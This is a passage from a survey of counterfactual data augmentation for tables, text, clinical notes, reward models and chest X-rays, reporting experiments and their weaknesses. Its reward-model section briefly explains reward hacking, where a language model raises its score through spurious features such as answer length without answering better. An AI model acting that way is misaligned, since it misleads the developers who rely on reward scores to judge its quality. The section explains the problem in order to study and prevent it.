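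Adding altered copies of any kind might help a neural network, for example by prolonging its training. Mohebbi and colleagues tested a version that alters every feature, without first filtering out those linked to the residual. On three datasets, this version reduced the neural network's error by 14–16%, compared with 39–58% for the full method. Choosing the right features therefore seems to account for more than half of the benefit.

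They also examined how the benefit depends on the number of records, using simulated data with the formula

Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + Z

where Z is noise independent of the features. The method helped most with between 2,500 and 20,000 records. With fewer, the first model was too inaccurate for its residuals to mean much, and with more than 30,000 there was little left to improve. This range is specific to the simulation. On the real house-price data, the neural network's error fell by 41% with only 200 records.

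Stronger models gain less here too. CatBoost, a boosted-tree model that needs relatively little data, had an average reduction of about 5% with 500 records, and less with 300 or 700. Linear regression gained essentially nothing, and the method's built-in validation test rejected the synthetic cases every time. This is expected because each synthetic label is the original line's prediction plus one of that line's errors, so fitting a new line to all the records gives almost the same line.

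The rival methods were much less reliable than residual augmentation, which increased error in only one of 18 comparisons, by 2%. C-Mixup, which blends records with similar outcomes, more than doubled the neural network's squared error on the Parkinson's data. CTGAN, a generative model for tables, increased it about 31-fold on house prices. But Mohebbi and colleagues tuned residual augmentation, their own method, and ran the others at their recommended default settings, so tuning might have prevented some of these failures. On house prices, C-Mixup and another rival, Anchor Data Augmentation, reduced the neural network's error by 51% and 53%, compared with 42% for residual augmentation.

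### What random splits leave untested

All these studies split their records at random, so they measure how well a method makes up for having few examples, not how well it predicts when conditions change.

A random split can even hide the lack of examples. If Temraz and colleagues had split the grass records at random, the training set would have included some farms' records from July 2018. The model could then have forecast growth on one farm from growth on a similar farm in the same week of the drought. Testing on a year later than the training data prevents this.

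The Parkinson's data have a similar weakness. The 5,875 voice recordings come from only 42 patients, so a random split puts recordings of the same patient in both the training and test sets. A model can do well by recognising the patient and estimating a score between that patient's scores in the training set. The neural network's 47% gain, the largest in the table, may therefore be weak evidence about predictions for a new patient.

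A real improvement in AUC would hold under label shift, where only the class frequencies change and the classifier would need only a new cutoff. But it might not hold under concept shift, which changes how the features relate to the outcome.

Some of these tables would allow a harder test than a random split. The wind data, for example, are daily averages from Irish weather stations between 1961 and 1978, so researchers could train on the earlier years and test on the later ones. Even with a random split, which puts neighbouring days in both the training and test sets, residual augmentation reduced the squared error on the full wind dataset by only 6% for the neural network and 1% for the boosted trees.

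## Experiments with edited text

Text suits these experiments better than tables because its labels are easier to check and researchers can easily test a model on text from another source. The results conflict. Edited film reviews helped models classify reviews of other products, but edited sentence pairs were no more useful than the same number of ordinary ones.

### People as editors

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to write counterfactuals by revising film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One edit raised a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8, and another put scare quotes around the original praise. Two workers edited each of 2,500 IMDb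 reviews. Kaushik and colleagues checked every edit, rejected about 2% and kept one per review, which left 1,707 pairs of reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

The researchers also edited sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset that labels whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Workers changed one sentence at a time to fit each of the two other labels, so every original pair has four edited versions. For example, "Students are indoors" became "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts a first sentence about a lecture hall. Three other workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The training set has 6,664 edited pairs. The whole project cost $10,778.

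Models trained only on the original reviews often failed on the edited ones. A linear classifier that uses only word frequencies was right on 80% of original reviews but 51% of edited ones, about the same as guessing. BERT, a 2018 language model already trained on a large body of text, was right on 87% of original reviews and 82% of edited ones. With the edits added to the training data, the linear classifier scored 84% on original reviews and 87% on edited ones, and BERT scored 89% and 95%.

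The gains on edited reviews are weak evidence, because the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. Text from other sources is a better test. The table compares training on 3,400 original reviews with training on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 edits, so both training sets are the same size.

| Model | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 74.7% → 77.1% | 61.2% → 66.5% | 81.8% → 87.6% |
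| Naive Bayes | 66.9% → 82.6% | 64.6% → 73.9% | 77.5% → 89.6% |
| Bi-LSTM (a small neural network) | 65.9% → 82.7% | 55.3% → 68.7% | 78.0% → 86.2% |
| ELMo (an early language model) | 79.1% → 78.4% | 69.5% → 70.0% | 82.0% → 87.2% |
| BERT | 80.0% → 85.1% | 79.3% → 82.9% | 85.3% → 89.4% |

The edited set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons. The linear classifier's weights partly explain why. When the classifier is trained on the original reviews, "horror" counts toward a negative label and "romantic" toward a positive one. Editors had no reason to change these words, so each now appears in both the positive and negative versions of a review and no longer predicts the label.

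The edits cost 65 cents each, though, and film reviews with star ratings are plentiful. Trained on 19,000 original reviews, BERT scored 93.2% on originals and 88.3% on edited reviews. Adding the 1,700 edits to the training data raised its score on edited reviews to 93.9% and left its score on originals unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues tested the effect of adding edits on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp only with the smaller training sets, so it is unclear whether the edits would still help there when added to 19,000 originals.

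The experiment on sentence pairs did not include a test on outside data. BERT trained on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs scored 73.5% on original pairs, compared with 77.8% for BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs alone. But on pairs with an edited first sentence, the model trained on the mix scored 64.6% and the model trained on originals scored 44.6%.

### Edits against ordinary sentence pairs

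*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares three training sets for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text: the 1,700 original pairs, those pairs with all their edits (8,300 in total), and 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The test pairs came from MNLI, a dataset for the same task whose first sentences come from ten sources of text, whereas SNLI's describe scenes.

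Models trained on the edited set had higher median accuracy over many training runs than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no higher than models trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to pay for edits if workers take as long to edit a pair as to write a new one. Khashabi and colleagues had found much the same for yes/no questions about a passage.

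The edited set's lower variety may be part of the explanation. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, about 70% as many as the ordinary set. A minimal edit repeats most of its original, so each example adds less new language.

However, the model trained on edits did worse on one test than the model trained on the 1,700 originals alone, even though its training data included all of those originals and 6,600 further examples with checked labels. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence of every pair, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Many models get these pairs wrong because they associate words such as "not" with contradiction.

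### The features that editors leave alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute these results to what the editors left unchanged. In their example, the first sentence describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza. The second says the two children are eating something, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to create a contradiction. The word "two" now appears once with each label. A model trained on this pair learns that the verb matters and the number does not, although changing "two" to "three" would also have created a contradiction.

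The edit leaves "two" in place while the label changes, just as it leaves "horror" in place in a film review. Nothing in the pair shows that one word is spurious and the other is not.

A linear model makes the cost precise. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let there be three groups of features:

- x₁: genuine features that editors change
- x₂: genuine features that editors leave alone
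- xₛ: spurious features

Each group of features equals yμ, with its own μ, plus random noise with a variance of 1. An edit moves x₁ to the average of the opposite class and reverses the label, but leaves x₂ and xₛ unchanged. In the combined original and edited data, x₂ and xₛ are therefore unrelated to the label, and least-squares regression gives both a weight of zero. If editors change every genuine feature, there is no x₂ and the result is the ideal model. Otherwise the model ignores the useful features in x₂ along with the spurious ones in xₛ.

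Suppose the genuine features together are as informative as the spurious ones, with ‖μ₁‖² + ‖μ₂‖² = 1 and ‖μₛ‖² = 1. Let a = ‖μ₁‖² be the share of the genuine signal that editors change. Joshi and He measure error as the average squared gap between a model's output and the ideal model's, in a population where the spurious features are pure noise. Under their definitions, this works out as

- without edits: 1/6
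- with edits: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

If editors change 80% of the signal, the error falls from 0.17 to 0.06. If they change only 30%, it rises to 0.27, so the model would have been better off without the edits. The two errors are equal at a = 0.5. (Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, which seems to be a slip in the algebra. The qualitative conclusion is the same.)

Kaushik and colleagues' data suggest that partial edits are normal. When two workers edited the same review, only about a quarter of the positions changed by either worker were changed by both. Evidently, a review could be reversed in many ways, and each worker used some of them. A large set of edits by different people can still cover most of the genuine features, but only if the editors' habits vary.

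To test the explanation on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 originals and their 700 edits, and the baseline had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs with each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
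|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on replaced words improved performance on replaced words but reduced it on every other type of edit. Training on insertions helped with insertions and with deletions, which are the same change in reverse, but lowered the score on negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements did less harm, probably because they include many kinds of change. Some of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs.

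The same experiment on yes/no questions gave different results. Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 ordinary questions with edited ones. Training on edits that replaced words then raised accuracy on every other type of edit, including by 10 points on changed numbers and 12 on replaced phrases. Negation edits were the only type that lowered accuracy on others, and only slightly. The remaining 8,700 ordinary questions may have kept the unedited features useful, whereas half of each SNLI training set consisted of edits. The linear example is consistent with this explanation, because a small share of edits would weaken the link between x₂ and the label but not remove it.

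Joshi and He fixed the total at 1,400 pairs and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit. Adding more edits of the same types was less useful. On sentence pairs, the edited set gave better results than ordinary pairs only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples, and on yes/no questions, more edits worsened results on text from other sources. Ordinary data keep adding new features as they grow, while editors tend to repeat the same kinds of change.

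RoBERTa, the stronger model, also gained less from edits than BERT did. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI after training on edits and 59.7% after training on ordinary pairs, a difference well within the noise. RoBERTa scored almost four points lower after training on edits (70.0%) than after training on ordinary pairs (73.8%).

Joshi and He also found a likely cause of the negation problem. In ordinary SNLI pairs whose second sentence contains a word such as "not", contradiction is already the most common label. The edits were supposed to break spurious links of this kind, but they made contradiction even more common in these pairs, because adding "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction and editors used it often. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs.

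### Training rules for partial edits

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this narrowing "myopia" and try to correct it in training, without collecting new edits. They first compare how closely two classifiers align with the ideal one. Let E, U and S be the squared strength of the weights that a classifier would give to edited, unedited and spurious features. The classifier trained with edits is closer to the ideal if

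U / E < S / (E + U)

In the linear example, S and E + U both equal 1, so edits help if they cover more than half of the genuine signal, as calculated above. Fan and colleagues argue that sentiment depends on relatively few features, most of which an editor changes, while the relation between two sentences depends on many. This is a plausible explanation for why edits worked for reviews and not for sentence pairs, but nobody has counted the features.

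Their remedy adds two penalties to the ordinary training loss:

loss = prediction loss + α · difference between datasets + β · difference within pairs

The first is the penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM), with the originals and the edits as the two training domains. The second pushes the model's internal representations of an original and its edit to be the same, except in the part that determines the prediction, on the reasoning that the edit should have changed only the label-relevant content.

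In the linear example, neither penalty could fully solve the problem. Unedited genuine features and spurious features behave identically in both the originals and the edits, so comparing the two datasets cannot separate them. Fan and colleagues show that a blend of the classifier trained on originals and the one trained with edits can be closer to the ideal than either, because it keeps some weight on the unedited genuine features, although it also keeps some on the spurious ones.

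The table shows average accuracy on outside text, which was three collections of reviews for sentiment and MNLI for sentence pairs.

| Training | BERT, reviews | RoBERTa, reviews | BERT, sentence pairs | RoBERTa, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 85.4% | 90.3% | 54.3% | 67.9% |
| With human edits | 88.4% | 91.6% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| With human edits and penalties | 90.1% | 93.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

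The penalties added 1.2 to 1.7 points. The gains from the edits are larger but harder to interpret, because the first row has fewer training examples. RoBERTa's 72.7% on sentence pairs is also slightly below the 73.8% that Joshi and He got from unedited pairs without penalties, although the two studies trained their models differently.

Fan and colleagues also tested two sets of edits made by programs that substituted words. Adding them lowered RoBERTa's average on outside reviews from 90.3% to 81.6% and 83.8%. The penalties raised these averages to 87.5% and 88.8%, but RoBERTa still did better without the edits.

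Some of the remaining mistakes are consistent with narrowing. One reviewer called a film predictable but said it had style and even some depth. RoBERTa trained on originals classified this as positive with 99% confidence, while the version trained with edits gave negative a slightly higher probability than positive. Fan and colleagues found that such errors were concentrated in sentences with complex structures. Editors mostly swap individual words, so training on their edits does little to teach a model how "but" affects a sentence's meaning.

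### Clinical notes in another caregiver's style

Feder and colleagues made cases that change only the caregiver's writing style and keep the label the same, so they did not have to decide which genuine features to edit. Their data include the author of each note, which their theorem requires.

The training notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records with more than 2 million notes by over 3,500 professionals. To change a note's style, Feder and colleagues applied the difference between a similar patient's two notes, the same calculation as for the two farms. The similar patient had comparable medication and laboratory results, and had the same caregiver for the progress note but a different one for the discharge summary. The calculation uses numerical representations of the notes, so most of the rewritten notes never existed as readable text.

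The task was to identify medical conditions in notes from i2b2-2010, a separate collection annotated under the same guidelines. Feder and colleagues compared their method with plain training, reweighting, IRM, a penalty on the link between predictions and caregiver, and an algorithm that minimises error for the group with the highest error. As another control, called naive augmentation, they asked a language model for more examples without matching any patients.

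On the outside notes, the matched cases raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 compared with plain training, averaged over five runs. All the robust training methods also helped, but less, and naive augmentation helped least. On notes from MIMIC-III itself, only naive augmentation improved results, and only slightly. The same pattern appeared when the task was to divide notes into sections and the test notes came from a private collection.

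The naive control also used generated text but did not match the other methods. This suggests that the gain came from choosing what to change, not simply from having more examples.

In a smaller experiment, Feder and colleagues selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning the food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating, then tested the models on reviews where this correlation had changed. A language model rewrote each review as a more or less talkative customer might have written it, using matched reviews as examples.

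| Training | Original data | Data with a changed link |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
| Naive augmentation | 80% | 62% |
| Rewriting with one matched example | 84% | 70% |
| Rewriting with matched reviews | 84% | 75% |

The full method gained 11 points under the shift and lost one without it. The researchers created the shift themselves and aimed the rewriting at the feature that shifted. The gain therefore shows how well the method works when the developer has identified the right problem, but it is little evidence of how well it handles unexpected shifts.

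Feder and colleagues also tested how good the rewriting has to be, using artificial data with eight caregivers. They made edits that moved the style only part of the way to its target. Even when the edits covered about 20% of the distance on average, augmentation still beat reweighting where the spurious link was strong. Incomplete edits like these do less harm than wrong ones, because they leave the diagnosis unchanged and move the style in the right direction.

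### Filters and freer edits

Language models made label-changing edits cheap enough to produce in large numbers and discard the bad ones. *DISCO* (2022) used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to edit sentence pairs, then filtered the results twice. Simple rules removed outputs that repeated the instructions, the worked examples or the other sentence in the pair. A teacher model, DeBERTa-v2, then measured how far each edit had moved the pair towards its new label y′:

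shift = p(y′ | edited pair) − p(y′ | original pair)

If the teacher gave "contradiction" a probability of 5% before the edit and 90% after it, the shift is 0.85. The filter keeps edits with a large shift, and a smaller model learns from them.

DeBERTa-v2 was among the best models for this task at the time, so it could contribute knowledge that the smaller model lacked. But it can still have the usual biases. If it also treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, edits that insert "not" will shift its predictions a lot and pass the filter easily, while subtler edits will fail. The filter could then make the surviving edits less varied, which Joshi and He's results suggest would make them less useful for training.

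Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, did not require edits to be minimal. Their program steers a language model towards the opposite sentiment while making it keep some of the original's content, so the result reads like a new review of the same subject. Adding these looser edits to the training data improved sentiment classification on both in-domain and out-of-domain text, and in some settings they helped more than human edits. This fits the explanation based on unedited features, because a freer rewrite leaves fewer features unedited. But it may also change spurious features, and the model can then learn new false links.

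### Recent tests with larger models

Wang and colleagues, who developed MACRO to produce better explanations of a model's decisions, also used its edits as training data. They fine-tuned Gemma3-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, to classify sentences by topic and Bible verses by theme in seven languages. They tested it only on unedited sentences and verses.

| Training data | Sentence topics | Bible verses |
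|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 49.0% |
| Originals | 92.5% | 76.9% |
| Originals and simple prompted edits | 91.8% | 75.2% |
| Originals and edits after ordinary fine-tuning | 93.0% | 76.6% |
| Originals and MACRO edits | 93.1% | 77.2% |

The simple edits came from prompting the model to find the most important words and replace them. For the other two sources, the model first learned to edit by imitating its best attempts, and in MACRO it also learned to avoid its worst ones. Only MACRO's edits raised accuracy on both tasks, while the simple edits lowered it on both.

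These differences are small. The scores imply test sets of 204 sentences and 111 verses in each language. Across all seven languages, MACRO's edits gained about nine correct answers on sentences and three on verses, while the simple edits lost about ten on sentences and thirteen on verses. The items are not independent, because they are translations of one another. MACRO's gain on the verses could easily be due to chance.

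It is unclear why the sources differed. The training sets included only edits that the model itself assigned to the intended class, so a better editor also contributed more examples. MACRO's edits succeeded slightly more often than the simple ones, but they were also more fluent and, on the verses, closer to the originals. The tests on original items show that poor edits can hurt a modern model on ordinary data, but they cannot show whether edits help under a distribution shift.

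Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *CoffeQA*, tested edits in distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. The task was to answer questions from a passage. GPT-4o-mini chose a different answer of the same type, such as another person or date, and altered the passage to support it. A score then determined whether to keep the case:

score = [L(new answer | question, edited passage) / L(new answer | question)] / (agreement + δ)

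L is the teacher's loss, which is low when the teacher assigns an answer high probability. Agreement measures the word overlap between the teacher's answer and the intended one, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. If the edited passage reduces the loss from 3.0 to 0.3 and the teacher gives exactly the intended answer, the score is about 0.1. The ratio filters out cases in which the teacher would have given the new answer without the passage.

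The students learned from between 16 and 256 examples. The training sets with and without edits were the same size, so half the examples in the edited set were real and half were edits. Kehelella and Dutta trained the students on one collection of questions, tested them on three others and averaged the results. The edits raised F1, here a measure of word overlap with the right answer, from 53.4 to 54.5 for a T5 student with 220 million parameters, and from 57.1 to 57.8 for a Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion. With only 16 examples, the Qwen2.5 student did better without edits on all three test collections.

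The control set is the same size but may be a weak baseline, because both sets used the questions on which the teacher was least certain, and Kehelella and Dutta found that students learn worse from such questions. The comparison shows that edits are useful alongside hard examples, but a random selection of real questions might have matched or beaten both sets.

The gains were larger when the test passages contained substituted answers, much like the training edits. On these passages, the Qwen2.5 student gained 4.3 points, compared with 0.7 on the outside collections. Learning to answer from an altered passage is useful, for instance when a document contradicts what a model learned in training, but it is a narrower skill than answering new kinds of question.

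### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores in training. If the reward model gives higher scores for a spurious feature such as length, the language model will learn to write longer answers instead of better ones. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. It also creates a distribution shift, because the new answers differ more and more from those in the reward model's training data.

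*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes Crome, a method that trains reward models on two kinds of counterfactual pairs. It divides an answer's attributes into causal ones, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which do not. In a *causal* pair, which is label-changing, a language model makes the answer better or worse in one causal attribute, such as accuracy. In a *neutral* pair, which is label-preserving, only spurious attributes change, so the two answers deserve the same reward.

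Reward models usually learn from comparisons. For a better answer A and a worse answer B, the standard loss is

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and σ is a function that turns the difference into a probability. Training therefore widens the gap between the two scores. For a neutral pair, the ideal gap is zero.

This form of training should reduce the narrowing that Joshi and He found. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Any feature with the same value in both answers cancels out of r(A) − r(B), so a pair that differs only in accuracy gives no evidence about clarity. In ordinary classification, by contrast, an unchanged feature appears with opposite labels, so it looks irrelevant. Causal pairs could still omit an attribute that nobody thought to vary, but they would not teach the model to ignore it.

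Neutral pairs are riskier because they teach a model to ignore the differences between two answers. If someone classes warnings as padding, one answer in a neutral pair might omit the warning about a drug's side effects, and the model would learn to give both answers the same reward. Attributes have to be correctly classed as causal or spurious for each question.

BERT could tell Kaushik and colleagues' edited reviews from the originals 77% of the time, so a reward model might also be able to detect rewritten answers. If a language model only ever made answers worse, the reward model could learn to penalise signs of rewriting. Including rewrites that improve answers helps to prevent this, because the rewritten answer is then sometimes the better one.

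### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Edits nearly always look useful when compared with training on the originals alone, as in Fan and colleagues' table and one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons. The advantage disappeared when Huang and colleagues compared edits with an equal number of new examples. *CORE* (2022), a later method that retrieves related text to guide its edits, also compares them with an equal number of ordinary examples.

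But the baseline cannot fully explain the difference, because Kaushik and colleagues also matched dataset sizes and still found gains of 4 to 5 points for BERT on outside reviews. The task probably accounts for some of it. Reversing the sentiment of a film review requires changing most of its opinions, while changing a single word can reverse the relation between two sentences. Reviews also contain obvious spurious words, such as genre names, that edits can neutralise.

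The gain from edits also depends on the strength of the model. On Amazon reviews, the Bi-LSTM gained 17 points and BERT gained 5. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, switching from BERT to RoBERTa without any edits raised accuracy on outside reviews by 4.9 points, while adding human edits to BERT's training data raised it by 3.0. Pretraining on more text already gives a model much of what it could gain from the edits. All these models are very small by current standards, so the gains from 2019 are a poor guide to how much edits would help a leading model today.

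Another reason Feder and colleagues' results differ is that they knew which feature was spurious, had records of it and tested on data where its link with the label was likely to change. Kaushik and colleagues' workers weren't told which feature was spurious. They changed whatever made the new label wrong and left everything else, which removes unknown spurious links but can also discard genuine ones.

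Findings on sentence pairs still conflict. Fan and colleagues report that edits generally beat the same number of ordinary examples for BERT and RoBERTa, even on sentence pairs, where Huang and colleagues found no advantage and Joshi and He found a loss for RoBERTa. All three used the same human edits and tested on MNLI. Their training settings and samples of ordinary pairs differed, but no experiment has isolated the effect of either difference. Training on replaced words also helped a model a lot with other edits to yes/no questions but little with other edits to sentence pairs, and the reason is uncertain. Joshi and He changed both the task and the share of edits in the training set, so an experiment that varied only the share would help explain the result.

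## Experiments with edited images

Image generators can now change one thing in an X-ray or photograph and leave the rest alone, as human editors did with film reviews. Several of the most detailed experiments use chest X-rays. Public X-ray collections record features that a model might use as a shortcut, such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray.

### How a generator changes one attribute

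Many current image editors are diffusion models. These models are trained on images with different amounts of random noise added, and learn to predict the noise so that they can remove it. In *Advances in Diffusion Models for Image Data Augmentation*, Alimisis, Mademlis and colleagues (2024) distinguish generating an entirely new image from altering a given one.

To alter a real image, the editor follows Pearl's three steps. It first runs the model backwards to convert the image and its recorded attributes into a pattern of noise (abduction). The noise should contain whatever the attributes do not describe, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. The editor then changes one attribute, such as sex from female to male (action), and generates an image from the same noise and the new attributes (prediction).

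The change is often too faint, so editors strengthen it with *guidance*. If ε is the model's noise estimate, a is the full list of attributes after the edit, and ω is the strength of the guidance, then

guided estimate = ε(no attributes) + ω · [ε(a) − ε(no attributes)]

With a guidance strength ω above 1, the image moves further toward all the listed attributes, including those that should stay the same. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which making a person smile also made them look older and added glasses. The paper instead uses one strength for the changed attributes and another for the rest. In chest X-rays edited to change the patient's sex, ordinary guidance made the other attributes easier for a classifier to recognise, raising its AUC for them by 10.7 points. With separate strengths, the increase was 0.6 points.

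Separate strengths may not help if the generator has learned to associate two attributes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an editor that put dark patches on some women's chins when making the women look older, because the older men in its data were more likely to have beards.

Side effects like these can make a training label wrong. *RoentMod* describes an editor that adds a chosen finding to a normal chest X-ray. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show only edema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35–50% of those meant to show other findings. An enlarged heart with edema is realistic, because heart failure often causes edema, but labelling the heart as normal in these images would usually be wrong. The developers instead used the radiologists' rates as labels, giving every edema image a target of 0.92 for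 an enlarged heart. These labels are right on average but not for each image.

Side effects can also strengthen a correlation between attributes. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, compared editors that handle related attributes differently. One lets age and disease influence each other. When it added or removed a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the patient's apparent age changed by 9.7 years on average, compared with 3.8 years for an editor that lets age affect disease but not the reverse. The first editor made healthy patients look too young and sick ones too old, which exaggerated a real age gap of about four years.

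### The X-ray view as a shortcut

Xing and colleagues built a shortcut into their training data and tested whether edited images could remove it. Hospitals usually take a chest X-ray from behind if the patient can stand (the PA view) and from the front if not (the AP view). They selected images from a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection so that most images with an effusion were PA views. At the strongest bias level, 0.95, an effusion was present in 81% of PA images and 0.6% of AP images. A classifier could then label 97% of the training images correctly from the view alone. Even at the lowest level, 0.50, effusions were nearly twice as common in PA images as in AP images.

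The size-matched training sets contained twice as many images as the original set. The doubling suggests that one view-flipped copy of every image was added. If so, the link between view and effusion disappears, because both views then have the same number of images and of effusions. Duplicating images from the rare combinations of view and disease can also balance the numbers, but at the strongest bias level only 31 AP images showed an effusion. Each would have to appear about 95 times to make all four combinations equally common.

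To measure reliance on the shortcut, Xing and colleagues flipped the view of each test image and counted how often the classifier's answer changed.

| Training data | Bias 0.50 | Bias 0.75 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| With duplicates of rare combinations | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| With ordinary distortions | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| With view-flipped copies | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

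Only the flipped copies kept the rate low at every level. The 59.3% figure has a standard deviation of about 20 points across five rounds of cross-validation. A separate experiment tested ten bias levels and gave 47% at the strongest. In that experiment, small random distortions of the test images did not produce a similar rise, so the classifiers were reacting to the flip rather than to image distortion in general.

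### Why the auditor should be independent

The flipped test images are synthetic too, and generators can leave traces, such as slight distortions around the lungs. A classifier trained on flipped copies might learn to give images with those traces the same answers as their originals, but still rely on the view in real X-rays. It would still pass the test if the same generator made the test images.

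Xing and colleagues therefore used two versions of their generator. According to their appendix, S-SPEC made the training copies and SA-SPEC made the test images. S-SPEC adapts only the part of a pretrained generator that controls an image's content, while SA-SPEC also adapts the part that encodes and decodes the image. The two versions leave different traces. When used to reproduce an NIH image without changing it, S-SPEC had an error of 0.092 on a measure of visual difference, compared with 0.015 for SA-SPEC.

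The separation is incomplete, because both versions appear to start from the same generator, pretrained on X-rays from Stanford, and could share some of its traces. The paper is also inconsistent about which version made the training copies. According to the main text, it was SA-SPEC, in which case the auditor was not independent at all. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it describes the experiment in more detail and gives the reason for using two versions.

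The classifiers' AUC on real images does not depend on any generator. In each cell below, the first number is for real test images and the second is for their view-flipped versions.

| Training data | Bias 0.50 | Bias 0.75 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.841 / 0.748 | 0.816 / 0.663 | 0.703 / 0.531 |
| With duplicates of rare combinations | 0.831 / 0.721 | 0.821 / 0.703 | 0.734 / 0.581 |
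| With ordinary distortions | 0.848 / 0.748 | 0.820 / 0.645 | 0.714 / 0.528 |
| With view-flipped copies | 0.852 / 0.805 | 0.819 / 0.760 | 0.712 / 0.683 |

Training on flipped copies helped a lot on flipped test images but hardly at all on real ones. At the strongest bias level, training on duplicates gave a slightly higher AUC on real images than training on flipped copies, though the differences were within the variation between rounds.

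This would be expected if the real test images had the same bias as the training data, because the shortcut would still work. Xing and colleagues do describe their test sets as biased, but the test images cannot have been as biased as the training images. At a bias of 0.95, a classifier that used only the view would have an AUC of 0.96 on equally biased test images, and their classifier scored about 0.7. A classifier that had stopped relying on the view should therefore have done better on the real test images.

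The classifiers may have learned to ignore the generator's version of the view but not the real one. Alternatively, the flipped copies may have removed the shortcut but blurred some signs of disease. Comparing the classifiers' average scores for healthy patients in real PA and AP images would help distinguish these explanations.

The generator was much better at changing the view than at changing the disease, so it is a much better source of label-preserving cases than of label-changing ones. A classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of the images whose view was changed. A second classifier's effusion prediction matched the original label in 73% of these images, but that classifier also makes many mistakes on real images, so the share of labels that the change made wrong is unknown. When the generator was supposed to add or remove an effusion, the same classifier's prediction matched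 the intended label in 66% of cases. For six outside classifiers, the figure was between 32% and 47%.

### Edited images compared with newly sampled ones

Ibrahim and colleagues asked whether an altered copy of a real X-ray is more useful than a new synthetic one. They introduced an artificial link between pleural effusion and sex into training data from CheXpert, the Stanford collection. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men in the training data were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They trained a generator on these biased images and used it to make one synthetic image for each real one, with the proportions reversed. They then tested effusion classifiers on ordinary CheXpert images without the artificial link.

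They also varied the share of labelled data from 1% to 100% by hiding recorded attributes. The table shows the AUC averaged over bias levels of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. In the "causal" columns, the generator uses a diagram in which age affects effusion and both affect lung volume.

| Share of data labelled | No synthetic images | Edited, other attributes fixed | Edited, causal | Newly sampled, causal |
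|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.862 | 0.865 | 0.871 | 0.864 |
| 20% | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.850 | 0.856 |
| 10% | 0.804 | 0.812 | 0.840 | 0.839 |
| 5% | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 1% | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.791 | 0.810 |

Synthetic images added little when all the labels were used. The largest average gain, 1.3 points, came from edited images made by the generator that lets age and disease influence each other, and the table omits these images. Edited images did slightly better than newly sampled ones with all the labels, but worse when labels were scarce. Each figure behind these averages comes from three runs, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so the smaller differences may be noise.

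The edited images looked more realistic even when they were less useful. With 1% of the data labelled, the causal generator's edited images had a Fréchet inception distance of 1.73 from the real ones, compared with 3.31 for its newly sampled images (lower means more similar). But the sampled images were more diverse on several measures, such as their average distance from one another. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that edited images lack variety when there are few labelled originals to edit.

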